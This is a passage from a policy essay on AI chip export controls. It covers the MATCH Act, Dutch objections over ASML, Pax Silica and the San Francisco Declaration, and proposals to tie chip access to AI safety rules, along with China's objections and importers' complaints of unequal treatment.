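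The technical case for the MATCH Act is sound, since SMIC would struggle to keep its machines running without ASML's engineers. The Dutch object mostly over who decides and who bears the cost. A club could address the cost with money, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did. A 2 percent levy on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which is about $430 billion a year at the rate of its October quarter, would raise $8.6 billion, enough to cover ASML's lost sales. No government has proposed this, and Nvidia would fight it, but it would shift some of the cost to the industry that gains most from ASML's restraint.

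### Threats to importing countries

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens governments that have made no commitment to control chips. It says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require licences for more chip exports, downgrade those countries' status in American export law, and blacklist the companies and people involved. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five that now need a licence for advanced chips.

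Such threats can work quickly on a government that wants to keep its data-centre boom going, but they can easily cause resentment. The Multilateral Fund paid for customs training that helped developing countries catch smuggled CFCs. Malaysia would be better able to police chip resellers if the United States paid for inspectors as well as threatening tariffs.

### Pax Silica is not yet a supplier club

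Pax Silica is the nearest thing to an organization behind the chip controls. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 as a grouping for AI supply chains. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), it began with seven countries (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and had 25 signatories by August 2026. The Netherlands and the European Commission joined on the same day in June, during a visit that Sjoerdsma made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act.

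The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to prosperity, technological progress and reliable supply chains. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration isn't legally binding. Members haven't agreed on a common control list or a duty to respect one another's export refusals. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is broadly sympathetic to the grouping but found few tangible results in mid-2026. One was a pilot project to modernize ports, starting in Panama, which could eventually help track shipments of AI chips.

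In November a smaller group, the United States and nine other countries, moved somewhat closer to export controls by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to identify the technologies behind AI that need more protection. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* quotes the declaration's American organizer, Jacob Helberg, as saying that the know-how, the machine and the port behind a chip can all be in different countries. The declaration creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

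*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the declaration's ten signers as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Two of the most important suppliers, Taiwan (home to TSMC) and the Netherlands (home to ASML), did not sign, although Helberg expected the Dutch to do so a week later.

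Singapore's case shows how little membership guarantees. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November. Days later, BIS listed it among countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. BIS may have been right about the risk, given the Megaspeed investigation, but a club usually expects to settle such a matter with a member before punishing it.

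Pax Silica could still become useful, because its working groups would be a convenient place for Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States to start exchanging notices of refused sales. The other 20 members wouldn't have to take part.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Some researchers have proposed giving the controls an aim that more countries could accept. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on Article III of the NPT. An international AI agency would set safety and security standards for training the most advanced models and check that countries apply them. Parties would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that failed could try again after fixing its rules.

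The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe makes a similar proposal in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undermining the rules. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

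Both proposals would fix the main political weakness of the present controls, because the members would have to follow the rules too. Belfield also points to a selfish reason for countries to join. A government that has imposed costly safety rules on its own companies won't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracts developers by having no such rules.

Atoms for Peace also shows how a supply agreement can go wrong. The United States supplied heavy water for CIRUS, the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, in return for a vague promise of peaceful use. A chip agreement could go wrong in the same way if it supplied chips before anyone could check that recipients were following the safety rules. Inspectors can't yet verify what a large cluster is training.

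The United States would also need to bind its own companies to safety rules before it could make chip sales depend on similar ones. Belfield was writing in September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order that required American developers to report their largest training runs.

### China's objections

Chinese officials and state media object both to particular controls and to the groups behind them. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signers "an exclusive small circle" that is politicizing the AI supply chain. Ma quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, as saying that the MATCH Act places American authority above other countries' sovereignty.

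A defender of the controls could reply that China has itself belonged to a supplier club, the NSG, since 2004 and has written similar powers into its own law. CSIS reports that these powers let Beijing restrict exports to a single country and apply its controls to goods outside China. In 2025 China also blocked exports of ordinary chips made by the Dutch-based company Nexperia, and carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks.

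This answers the charge that export controls are illegitimate in themselves, but not the charge that the chip controls are aimed at China. The NSG admitted China after China accepted the group's rules, whereas the chip controls offer no such route.

Belfield acknowledges that China could see a Secure Chips Agreement as hostile but replies that it would at least offer a way to get chips, which the 2024 controls did not. That reply is weaker now that China can apply for H200s without adopting any AI safety law. The agreement would be stricter in that respect. Access is also a smaller reward than it looked, because the Chinese government has been turning H200s away to build up its own industry. An offer of access works best on governments that have no hope of making their own chips, though China might still want newer ones.

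### Complaints of a two-tier order

Countries that only buy chips have a separate complaint about unequal treatment. The Biden administration's scheme of January 2025 exempted 18 friendly countries from its ceilings, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. The other 17, including Poland, would have faced limits that France and Germany would not, although goods are supposed to move freely within the EU. Similarly, under the November 2026 rule, chips for a Malaysian cloud company now need a licence that chips for an American company in Malaysia usually don't.

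The NPT is openly unequal too, since it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Most other countries accepted it because they feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented the great powers', and because the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament. The first promise was worth something, though progress on the second has been poor. A chip club offers much less to a country like Indonesia, whose security hardly depends on how many H200 chips Alibaba owns.

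Belfield expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to dislike his agreement for this reason, but he answers that export controls already affect the whole market and will continue anyway. That is a fair argument for replacing the present system with a better one, but it gives importers no reason to help enforce either system. The offer would be more attractive if any country could qualify by passing a published test, such as regular audits of its resellers, and was then guaranteed chips. The Emirati government signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it seems to have decided that it can get a better deal from inside.

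### Will others join if a few producers act first?

The older arrangements all grew far beyond their founders, and people who propose a chip club often hope for the same.

A few producers can act first, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did in 2022 and 2023. With Taiwan and South Korea, they could keep China well behind for some time, as CoCom did with the Soviet Union, provided that the United States consults the others and shares the cost. The MATCH Act would do the opposite. The Dutch would probably comply if it passed, but they would have less reason to adopt the next control voluntarily, and the United States depends on Dutch officials to notice when ASML's parts go missing.

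The rest of the world is much less likely to follow. Countries joined the older arrangements because they agreed with the aim and, in the case of CFCs, because joining also brought trade and money. Pax Silica has 25 signatories, but none of them had to turn away a customer, so it isn't evidence that other countries would follow. Most countries don't want to help the United States beat China, and many sell more to China than to the United States.

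A club that wants wider support therefore needs a narrower aim. China could also accept keeping large clusters away from terrorists, or from anyone who trains the most dangerous models without safety checks, much as the Soviet Union accepted limits on nuclear exports during the Cold War. Washington could pursue both aims, but it should keep them in separate agreements. If it uses a safety agreement to hold back Chinese companies that follow the rules, other governments will treat the agreement as part of the US rivalry with China, and China will have no reason to join.
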